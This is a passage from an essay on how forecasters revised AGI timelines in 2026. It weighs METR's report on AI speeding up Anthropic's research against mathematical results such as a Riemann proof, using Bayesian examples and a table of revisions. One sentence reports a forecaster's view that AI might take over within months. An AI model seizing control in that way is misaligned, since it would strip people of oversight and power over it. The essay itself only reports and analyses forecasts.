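The largest revisions came in November 2026, and the forecasters who made them attribute them to a METR report about Anthropic. The dates alone might suggest that mathematics prompted the revisions, since they fell between OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof.

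*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration.

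Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They named METR's report as the biggest of many influences, so the October proofs could have played a smaller part.

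METR's finding can separate the broad view from the checkable-only view, which a theorem can't do. After the proof in the earlier example, the broad view stood at 48%, the checkable-only view at 32% and the slow view at 20%. If METR's finding had a 40% chance under the broad view, 10% under the checkable-only view and 5% under the slow view, the broad view would rise to 82%. However, METR measured progress with an index that combines many AI tests, and most such tests have checkable answers. If the finding was therefore 30% likely under the checkable-only view, the broad view would rise only to 64%. METR's report also covers only one company, and a month earlier Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own research.

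Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other people's reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. This was a much larger change than he had promised to make after an olympiad gold, but he was responding to METR's report 16 months after the medal, so it doesn't show how the medal affected his forecasts. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

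Others thought the new dates were much too early. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published the day after the Riemann announcement, compared forecasts with data OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart gave time horizons 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and the gap was growing. In April, Greenblatt had estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks were only two or three times as long as those on ordinary work at AI companies, and had seen no sign that this gap was growing rapidly. If Naam's figures are right, recent forecasts rely on a measure that has become much less representative of AI research.

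### Who credited mathematics, and who had reason to

The table lists each forecast revision with the mathematical results that came shortly before it. Greenblatt's 2026 probability applies to a deadline one day earlier than his 2025 probability did, so the two are comparable.

| Forecaster and date | Change | Main reason given | Recent mathematics result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | All AI research automated by the start of 2029: 25% to 15% | No jump in software ability | Olympiad gold |
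| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Coding | First Proof |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | All AI research automated by the end of 2028: 15% to 26% | Large, checkable software projects | First Proof |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 to November 2027 | Speed-up of programmers, and revenue | Full olympiad marks |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher now likely in 2027 | METR's report | OpenAI's October release |
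| Häggström, November 2026 | AI able to start improving itself "within months" | Mathematics | Riemann hypothesis |

Häggström is the clear exception, saying directly that the mathematical achievements of 2026 suggest very little time is left. But he gives no probability, and he links the phrase "within months" to his own earlier post about shrinking timelines, so his dates were already short before the Riemann proof. The year 2035 that he and Yudkowsky quote from Metaculus was the forecast for a proof of the hypothesis, not for AGI. That forecast was nine years too late, but this doesn't mean Metaculus's AGI forecast is off by the same amount.

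An AGI date can also be adjusted for forecasters' track records. Todd found that what AI company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast was 2026 or 2027, and multiplying the wait by the same one to three gives a range of 2026 to early 2034. That range is too wide to be much help, and Todd's rule comes from only 18 months of forecasts.

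The forecasters with the earliest dates had a good reason not to react to mathematics. Someone who assigns 60% to the broad view, 35% to the checkable-only view and 5% to the slow view has almost no probability left to shift away from the slow view. With the same chances as before, a famous proof raises that person's probability of AGI within ten years only from 49% to 51%. A report on the speed of AI research matters far more to them.

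The results should matter most to people who expect AGI late. Someone who starts with 5% on the broad view, 15% on the checkable-only view and 80% on the slow view should raise their AGI forecast from about 11% to 19%. Many LEAP panelists may be in roughly this position, since their median year for AGI was 2050 when they were surveyed, four months before AI solved its first Millennium problem.
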